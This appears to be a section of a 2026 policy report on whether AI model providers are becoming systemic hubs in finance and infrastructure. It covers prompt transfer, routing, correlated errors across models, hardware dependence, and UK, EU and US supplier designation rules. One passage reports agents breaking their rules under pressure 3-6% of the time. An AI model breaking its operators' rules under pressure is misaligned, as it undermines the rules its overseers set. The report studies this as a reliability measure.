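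Prompts tuned for one model work fairly well on others, on average. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned a prompt to each of 11 models and tested it on the others, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%, but nearly a tenth of the answers differed from those the models gave with their ordinary prompts. After a similar change, a bank could see stable accuracy while many customers got a different decision.

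Some prompts also transfer badly, which the average does not show. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving a prompt from one model to another raised the second model's score on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 cases, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in two. The prompt that had helped its own model most lowered the scores of five of seven other models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes prompts that researchers had shortened as far as they could while keeping them working on one model. One made for a Qwen model failed on all five other models. Tuning prompts heavily for one model may therefore make a service harder to move to another, though these are only two cases.

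Small differences between models can matter more when the model has to follow rules. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that, after coming under pressure to break its rules, an agent kept to them 97.1% of the time when it ran on Gemma and 93.8% when it ran on GLM. A company that moved from Gemma to GLM would therefore see its agent break the rules under pressure more than twice as often, 6.2% of the time instead of 2.9%.

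Switching providers in the middle of a job has a separate cost. Providers keep a processed copy of a long conversation, called a cache, and charge much less to continue from it. A new provider has no cache and has to process the whole conversation again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that the new provider charged about 13 times as much as the old one would have charged to continue with a history of 10,000 tokens, and about 26 times as much with 200,000 tokens. The missing cache explains the difference, since without one the old provider would have charged nearly twice as much as the new one for the same history. The extra charge is temporary because the new provider soon has its own cache. It would hardly affect a fraud score, which needs only a short request, but it could affect a company with thousands of agents halfway through long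 jobs.

### How routing works, and how little it improves answers

Routing software sits between a company's applications and several models. For each request, the router considers only the models that are available and allowed to receive the data. It picks one based on price, speed and the type of question, and tries another if the call fails. A variant called a cascade sends every question to a cheap model first, then passes it to a more expensive one only if the answer looks doubtful.

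Routing requests among several companies that host the same model can save money. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared prices for about 1.5 million requests to one open-weight model and found that routing them this way cost 37.8% less than paying the official price. The comparison doesn't show that every host's answers were equally good.

It is much harder to get better answers by choosing a model for each question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mixture of benchmarks. The best single model got 92.3% of questions right. A perfect router, which chose a model that answered correctly whenever there was one, would have got 96.7%. A router trained on past questions closed about 9% of that gap, though the true figure could be zero. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini a summary of every model's strengths and asked it to choose,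 but it sent every question to the same model. A question's wording apparently contains little information about which model will get it right.

Routing around outages is easier, because the router only has to detect that a model isn't responding and find another that is good enough. Chen's results are therefore only weak evidence against routing as protection from outages, although the router adds another component that can fail.

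Few companies seem to spread their work evenly across AI models. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that applications on the routing service OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. But Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that most firms still concentrate on one model, and their use of others looks more like experimentation. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) adds that OpenRouter's data leave out large enterprises with negotiated contracts, which probably switch models more slowly.

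Even OpenRouter's customers, who can switch models easily, don't treat them as interchangeable. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which only their providers or licensed partners can run, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open-weight models that reached about 90% of their performance. *State of AI* (2026) reports that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Customers must see differences that benchmarks miss, or care more about quality than about saving a small amount. But a programmer who pays eight times as much for the best model may still be able to use a cheaper one temporarily.

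### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model makes an unusually secure backup because no provider can switch off a customer's own copy, but it is somewhat less capable than the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an organisation that can't use Chinese models has a backup about three months further behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4.

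Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* estimated four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or not, so a bank that runs its own tests may find a larger gap than the public rankings suggest.

For much routine work, it doesn't matter if open-weight models lag the best closed models by a few months. A hospital that was satisfied in August with the best closed model's summaries of its records should find an open-weight model of the same ability good enough in December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that either kind can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, while tasks of 8 to 12 hours still favour closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open technology,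 but Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also expects open models to take on more repetitive automation and back-office work, while closed labs keep an advantage elsewhere.

The gap between open-weight and closed models matters more in the race to find security flaws before attackers do. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index for cybersecurity. On that index, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matches the scores the best closed models had reached at least half a year earlier.

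A backup model also needs hardware to run on. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which at one byte each fill more than a terabyte of fast memory. Few hospitals have that much to spare. A hospital that rents the machines from a cloud provider can replace its model provider, but it still depends on the cloud provider.

### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Even if a customer can reach a second model, it may not do any better than the first. This concern comes from research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations use the same algorithm to make decisions.

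In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that this can leave everyone worse off even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces and never breaks down. In their model, two firms hire from the same candidates, one after the other. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a shared algorithm. Suppose these are the percentages of a firm's hires that work out:

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
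|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 79% | 77% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 85% | 78% |

The numbers are invented, but they follow the structure of the proof. Each firm gets better hires with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 78%. They would have got 79% if both had kept using their own staff, because the firm that chooses second can often still get its own first choice when the rankings are separate. When both firms use the same ranking, it has to take the algorithm's second choice.

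In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied cases where the same person gets a bad result from every system, which they called outcome homogenisation. They measured it by comparing the actual rate of such cases with the rate expected by chance. For example, if three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants and their mistakes are independent, 0.8% of good applicants would be rejected by all three. If the real figure is 4%, the measure is five. They proposed that systems with shared components, such as training data, produce more of these cases. Their experiments supported this for shared data, but the results for shared base models were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted the models.

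### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public ranking, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another.

| | 349 models | 71 models |
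|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, on average | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if they guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if one company made both | 7 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

Models of similar size also agreed more, but accuracy had a larger effect in the second dataset. According to Kim and colleagues' statistical model, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. This is a problem for a bank that buys from the two best providers on the assumption that their models will make different mistakes.

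Some pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. When Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. For this purpose, a customer who bought both would effectively have had only one model.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers each picked a quarter at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Part of that difference is reasonable, because 20 careful human recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable.

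Later studies have found similar patterns. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two models always fail together. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

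$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $r$ is the average correlation. Adding more models hardly helps, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

Code has the same problem, which matters for build-time use. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, the vote achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. In an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs that people had written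 separately also often failed on the same inputs. A bank that replaces five human teams with five models may therefore lose less independence than it appears to.

### What a second model is worth

Kim and colleagues' 60% is the chance that two models choose the same wrong answer once both are wrong. The value of a backup depends on how often both are wrong at all. If two models each fail with probability $p$, and the correlation between their failures is $r$, then:

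$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With $p = 0.01$ and $r = 0$, both models fail with probability 0.0001, or on about 100 payments in a million. With $r = 0.3$, the probability rises to 0.00307, or about 3,070 payments in a million. When one model fails, the other also fails about 31% of the time, so the backup still catches most mistakes, but far fewer than the bank might expect.

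Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much choosing models from different families reduces shared errors. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using small programs called probes that read a model's judgment from its internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Yet the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. They conclude that a model's accuracy matters more than its family.

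That conclusion may not apply to very reliable systems. The formula gives these chances that both models fail:

| Error rate of each model | No correlation | Correlation of 0.26 | Correlation of 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.37% |

Models that make many errors will often be wrong on the same tasks by chance, so using different models can remove only part of the overlap. As errors become rarer, this chance overlap shrinks until nearly all that remains comes from correlation. Infrastructure needs low error rates, so diversity should matter more there if the correlation stays similar when errors are rare. These experiments used much harder tasks, so they don't show whether it does.

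Company names are only a rough guide to diversity among models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead measured how well pairs of answers from 38 models compressed together, which indicates how much structure the answers share. Models whose answers had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen using this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. This is a useful improvement, but the models' errors were still far from independent.

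Comparing models in pairs can also make a larger group look safer than it is. Suppose two groups of three models each answer four questions:

| Who gets it wrong? | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | All three | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| Group B | Nobody | Models 1 and 2 | Models 1 and 3 | Models 2 and 3 |

In both groups, every model gets two questions wrong and every pair shares one mistake, so the correlations between pairs are identical. But all three models in Group A fail together on a quarter of the questions, while the three in Group B never all fail together. Chen found a real case closer to Group A. In a larger test, all 67 models, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, compared with the rate of about 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs. A customer with contracts at every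 major provider would still have had no working backup for those problems.

### Chips, power and cloud

Models that give different answers can still depend on the same equipment. Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, tried to express this as a single number. They scored five inputs from 0 (secure) to 1 (extremely vulnerable) and combined them:

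$$\text{Index} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{5} (1 - V_i)^{\alpha_i}$$

$V_i$ is the vulnerability of input $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The formula multiplies the inputs because a developer with plenty of chips but no electricity can't train anything.

| Input | Vulnerability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Energy | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Capital | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Talent | 0.54 | 0.10 |
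| Data | 0.29 | 0.05 |

They report an index of 0.82, which they call extreme. The figures behind the computing score are the most persuasive part. NVIDIA has 86% of the market for AI processors, and Taiwan has 92% of the capacity for making the most advanced chips. A customer who switches from OpenAI to Google depends less on NVIDIA, because Google designs its own processors, but probably still depends on Taiwan.

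The index itself is much weaker evidence. A language model helped to suggest the weights, and with equal weights the index falls to 0.55. The paper also seems to contain an arithmetic error, because the published scores and formula give about 0.81 and 0.59. The energy score is high because AI's energy use is growing by 15% a year and world energy production by only 4%. By that standard, any industry that grows quickly enough gets the maximum score, however little power it uses. When Pirrone and colleagues left out the two indicators they trusted least, the index rose to 1.00, which should mean that production is impossible. They took this as support for their findings, but developers were releasing new models at the time, so it looks more like a fault in the formula.

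The index also measures the risk to making new models, not to running existing ones. If Taiwan's factories closed tomorrow, the bank's fraud model would keep working on the chips already installed, perhaps for years, though a provider would struggle to add customers. A power cut or cloud failure could stop the model within seconds, but the index counts cloud companies only as investors in AI developers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes cloud providers as suppliers of ready-made models that other firms build into their products. A bank could therefore buy fraud detection and customer service from two unrelated firms and find that both depend on the same model in the same cloud.

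### From benchmarks to live services

Benchmark studies measure wrong answers, so they can't predict whether two providers will be offline together, as several were in September 2026. Simultaneous outages depend on the providers' data centres, networks and software updates. Two models could run in the same building or on different continents, however similar their errors are.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate how similar models are. Some benchmarks have mistakes in their answer keys, and good models will all "fail" those questions by giving the same correct answer. As models improve, these questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors, which could partly explain why accurate models seem to agree so much. Multiple-choice questions also give every model the same few tempting wrong answers.

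But the format can also hide failures. Chen asked models 79 graduate-level science questions. With multiple choice, every question was answered correctly by at least one model, perhaps sometimes by guessing. When the models had to write their own answers, there were 10 questions that none of them got right. A power company that asks an assistant why a transformer has overheated is asking an open-ended question of this kind.

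Whether two AI services make the same mistakes also depends on the rest of each service, not only the model. Two banks with the same model may make different mistakes because they use different prompts, customer records and safety checks. A faulty manual may lead two grid operators to make the same mistake if both supply it to their models, even when the models are different.

A bank could learn more by sending a copy of its real payments to a second model for a month and comparing the two models' decisions. This would show how many decisions would change if the bank switched, and staff could investigate each disagreement. But if both models approved the same fraudulent payment, it would count as an agreement, and the bank might not discover the fraud until a customer complained.

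## How regulators classify AI companies

Regulators can see how many banks depend on the same supplier, which no single bank can. Their lists of critical suppliers are therefore useful evidence of which companies are already hard to do without. But officials can list a company only if it meets a legal test, and the tests differ in what they measure. The first British and European lists for finance include the largest cloud companies but no company that only makes AI models.

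### How a supplier becomes critical in Britain

A critical third party is an outside supplier that the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, has placed under financial regulators' oversight. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, the Treasury can do this only if it believes that a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out two factors that officials must consider: how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that use them.

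The number of firms measures reach, and materiality comes close to measuring loss on removal. Neither factor covers authority. Replaceability isn't a separate factor, although a supplier that banks could replace in an hour would be unlikely to threaten stability.

A designation normally takes about six months:

1. The regulators recommend a supplier, although the Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
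2. The Treasury writes to the company, which usually has three months to respond.
3. Officials weigh the evidence and decide, generally within another three months.
4. The Treasury publishes regulations naming the company and tells it which of its services count as material.

The regulators can then demand information, assess the company's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, this oversight covers only systemic services to the financial sector. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

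On July 10, 2026, the UK Treasury named the first four critical third parties: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Treasury finding that more than 65% of UK organisations rely on these four for their infrastructure. Like most figures for reach, this doesn't show how many of those organisations could move to another provider.

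All four also sell access to AI models, so the regulators may already be able to oversee some models through these companies. Suppose one bank uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud and another buys the same model directly from OpenAI. If the regulators treat Microsoft's AI service as systemic, they can ask Microsoft how it would keep the first bank's service running. They have no such power over OpenAI, even though a fault in the model would affect both banks.

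### The call to designate AI companies

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. It also recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run stress tests for market shocks caused by AI.

In April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank of England was taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, confirmed that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services would put financial stability at risk. But Breeden wrote that the evidence suggested firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that posed a systemic risk, though the risks were likely to grow, "potentially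 rapidly".

This is the most direct official statement that AI models were not yet hubs in British finance. It is eight months old, and the Bank published its latest industry survey, covered earlier, only in October.

In January, the committee said the Treasury must designate the major AI firms within the year. Its chair, Meg Hillier, was less insistent after the July designations. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) quotes her as saying that "there may come a time" to consider designating specific AI firms. Hillier may have found the Bank's evidence persuasive, or the committee may just have got most of what it wanted.

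### What the Bank plans to test

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, expressed more concern than the April letter. It said that advances in AI, notably in agents and open-weight models, were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability and deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers".

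The report describes another kind of connection, through the complex and circular financing of AI investment. If a model provider couldn't repay its debts, its lenders could lose money even if they had never used its models. An AI company could therefore become important to the financial system as a borrower before it became important as a supplier. The critical third parties regime covers only services, so it would not address this risk.

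Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 operational resilience test will include threats from advanced AI. The test covers how firms would respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption, so AI seems to be included mainly as a tool for attackers. A bank could pass by restoring its systems within a day of an AI-assisted attack, even if it had no plan for its own fraud model becoming unavailable.

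The Bank is looking separately at how AI agents behave together. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, considered how agents at different firms could amplify market swings and cash shortages if they responded to similar information. Breeden's letter says that the Bank is also working on simulations of this herding. Herding can do damage even when every model is working, as can the correlated errors described in the previous section.

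None of these legal tests measures what Britain would lose if a leading model became unavailable. The Cabinet Office has reportedly ordered a study of the cost of losing access to frontier models, the most advanced ones. That study would better show whether AI systems are hubs, provided it separates losing one provider from losing all of them. If banks could switch from OpenAI to Google within a week, losing OpenAI alone might do little damage, even if losing every provider would do enormous damage.

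### Rules for the banks themselves

Regulators can also address dependence on AI by regulating the firms that use it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) distinguishes rules about trustworthiness, which concern whether an AI system is safe, fair and transparent, from rules about resilience, which concern whether a service can continue when part of it fails. A bank's fraud model could be accurate and well documented, but the bank might still be unable to make payments if the model failed.

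British financial firms already have to identify their important services, set a limit on how long each can be disrupted, and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. If a bank relies on an AI model to process payments, these rules cover its use of the model, whether or not the Treasury has designated the model's provider as a critical third party.

The rules work better for outages than for wrong answers. If a bank can tolerate a 24-hour interruption to payments and its fraud model goes down for three hours, the bank stays within its limit. Now suppose the provider updates the model, which then wrongly blocks 2% of the bank's 100,000 daily payments for 30 days. The bank would block 60,000 legitimate payments without exceeding a limit based only on time, because the service was never down. Shelby proposes that firms also set a limit for errors and switch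 to their fallback when a model exceeds it.

Shelby proposes that firms sort their AI systems by how critical they are and by what the firm could do without them. A firm can replace some systems with another model and run others in a reduced form, for example with staff or fixed rules. The most worrying are critical systems with no workable alternative. A bank that has scrapped its old rules for monitoring transactions may have such a system even if its records list "human review" as the fallback, because Shelby doesn't count a fallback that has no staff or funding.

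This classification is closer than the Treasury's test to this report's definition of a hub. But each firm applies it only to its own operations, so it can leave out a provider that matters to the whole system without being critical to any one firm.

### The EU's two approaches

The EU has separate laws for AI and for financial firms' technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets European supervisors designate some of these suppliers as critical. They consider how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are, and how far those customers rely on it for critical functions. They also consider how hard the supplier would be to replace, including whether real alternatives exist and how hard it would be to move data and work to them.

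DORA's test is closer than Britain's to the definition of a hub because it explicitly includes replaceability as a criterion. In November 2025, the supervisors published their first list, of 19 suppliers. It includes the same four cloud groups as the British list and companies such as Bloomberg, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, but no company whose main business is making AI models. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that supervisors will assess whether these companies can keep their services to financial firms resilient.

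One list names 19 suppliers and the other names four, which is a reason not to read too much into either. British and European banks buy much of the same technology, so most of the difference probably comes from the laws and from how selective officials want to be. The Treasury has said it expects to name only a small number. The absence of model providers from both lists is better evidence than their absence from one, but the European list is more than a year old.

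The AI Act, by contrast, defines systemic risk mainly by what a model can do. A general-purpose model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A model can therefore qualify before its provider has any customers in finance. The European Commission can also designate a model using other criteria, including its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

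Providers must evaluate these models, protect them from attackers, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, which include serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure. But they have no general duty to keep a model available, so a company could withdraw its model and still comply with the Act.

The Act has a separate high-risk category for AI used as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Its introductory text describes these components, such as systems that monitor water pressure, as protecting the infrastructure or people but "not necessary in order for the system to function". The category that seems most relevant to AI in critical infrastructure therefore mainly covers systems whose failure would be dangerous, even if the service would keep running without them.

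| Example | British or EU list of suppliers to finance | AI Act: systemic risk | AI Act: safety component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A huge new model that no financial firm uses | No | Yes | No |
| A small fraud model that 50 large banks can't work without | Possibly | Probably not | No |
| A small AI system that monitors pressure in a water network | No | No | Probably |

The fraud model in the second row is the clearest hub of the three, but it would probably fit neither of the AI Act's two categories. Hacker and colleagues' objection to the computation threshold, described earlier, is about cases like this.

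The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The rules for most high-risk uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure, were due to apply in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to delay them until December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into already regulated products, such as machinery, would apply from August 2028. Shelby wrote in July that the delay still needed formal adoption.

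### The American proposal

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that the president add AI to the 16 official critical infrastructure sectors in the United States. ARI's proposal uses four criteria from a framework that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, put forward in 2021.

A coherent sector should consist of assets or systems that provide common functions. ARI's AI sector would include companies that develop models, the data centres that run them, chip designers and manufacturers, and the platforms that deliver AI to users. These are all part of one supply chain, but they do very different jobs. A chip factory, for example, would need quite different protection from a chatbot company. Many members of the proposed sector also already belong to the information technology or communications sectors.

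As evidence that AI meets the criterion of debilitating effects if disrupted, ARI points to its wide use in government, defence, finance and energy, and to threats such as Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. ARI's most detailed evidence, though, shows that AI depends on electricity and communications. Large power transformers can take months or years to replace, most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and much of their traffic passes through a few exchange points. This evidence doesn't show that the country depends on AI, which is what the criterion requires.

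ARI gives one strong example of dependence in the other direction. If a cluster of large data centres suddenly disconnects during a power grid fault, the loss of demand can destabilise the whole region's supply and could cause a blackout. Having a backup model would not prevent this, because the data centres would be critical for the electricity they use, even if everyone could do without the models running in them.

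ARI argues that no current authority covers AI's risks at the scale its use demands. It lists threats it considers distinctive to AI, such as poisoned training data, stolen model weights and distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Some of these could be very damaging, but not all of them support the case that AI systems will become hubs. Stealing a model's weights, for example, leaves the original running, so a hospital that relies on it keeps its service. Poisoned data and the concentration of models among a few companies are more relevant, because one flaw could mislead many customers.

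Designation would give AI a lead federal agency, bring it under federal rules for reporting cyber incidents, and help companies and intelligence agencies share warnings. Officials would also identify the most important AI companies. Better coordination is probably ARI's strongest argument, because a power company and a model provider may each hold part of the information needed to stop an attack. Some of that coordination could also happen through existing sectors.

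Recent refusals show how officials might argue against designation. CISA had suggested evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology) as possible new sectors, but President Biden added neither in the 2024 update. Senior officials said that a separate space sector didn't make sense because space was already part of so many others, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough.

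ARI replies that existing agencies already regulated space, whereas AI has no comparable regulator. The distinction is reasonable, but the objection about space also applies to AI. ARI's case rests on AI's integration into finance, energy, defence and government, each of which already has an agency responsible for its security. Those agencies may know more than a new AI agency would about how a failure would affect a power station or a bank.

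Designation could also have drawbacks. A broad definition can spread attention too thinly, as when the list of key assets grew to include petting zoos. AI companies may also worry about the Defense Production Act, which the defense secretary threatened to use against Anthropic in February. It is among the powers ARI would have the lead agency coordinate. Designation would not by itself make any model easier to replace.

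### Not yet hubs, or not yet on the list

Model providers may be absent from the financial lists because they aren't yet hubs. In July the Treasury named only cloud companies, although it had the power to name a model provider and a parliamentary committee had publicly urged it to. Three months earlier, the Bank had found no systemic risk from the way firms were using advanced AI. The explanation also fits the survey finding that few firms let agents act with broad autonomy, and the lack of known disruption to critical services when leading models failed.

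The other explanation is that the rules are slow. The Financial Policy Committee began monitoring cloud providers in 2018 and concluded in 2021 that they could increase risks to financial stability. Parliament passed the law in 2023, the regime took effect in 2025, and the first designations came in 2026, eight years after monitoring began. Cloud companies were already critical before then. The committee published its assessment of AI in April 2025, so the same pace would put the first designation of a model provider in 2033. But the law now exists, so the Treasury could act within months.

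Regulators may also be focusing on the wrong part of the supply chain. Reed and colleagues argue that developers know a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while a bank knows how it uses the model but may not know the weaknesses. Rules aimed at the bank therefore don't reach others in the supply chain who hold some of the knowledge and control. The argument seems sound, although Microsoft funded the research and is a designated supplier, so it has an interest in how regulators divide responsibility.

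Overseeing AI models through the cloud companies that host them would cover only some failures. If a data centre loses power, Amazon or Microsoft can explain what happened and how they will prevent another outage. But if a model provider withdraws a model everywhere, as Anthropic did in June, the cloud operator can do nothing about it, even if its own systems are working. UK Finance, the banking trade body, warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once. It adds that the Bank of England also expects important suppliers to be resilient even if the Treasury hasn't designated them.

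The two explanations are compatible. Model providers were probably not critical to British finance when officials gathered their evidence, and the process could still be too slow for officials to notice when one becomes critical. The FCA's Mills Review expects much of finance's critical infrastructure to run on AI by 2030, according to HSF Kramer. From March 18, 2027, British firms will have to report more about their suppliers and operational incidents, partly to help regulators decide which suppliers to recommend for designation. If those reports show that many important services rely on one model provider, and the Treasury still designates only cloud providers, slow rules will be the better explanation. If they show that few do, the absence of model providers from the list will be much stronger evidence that they are not yet hubs.
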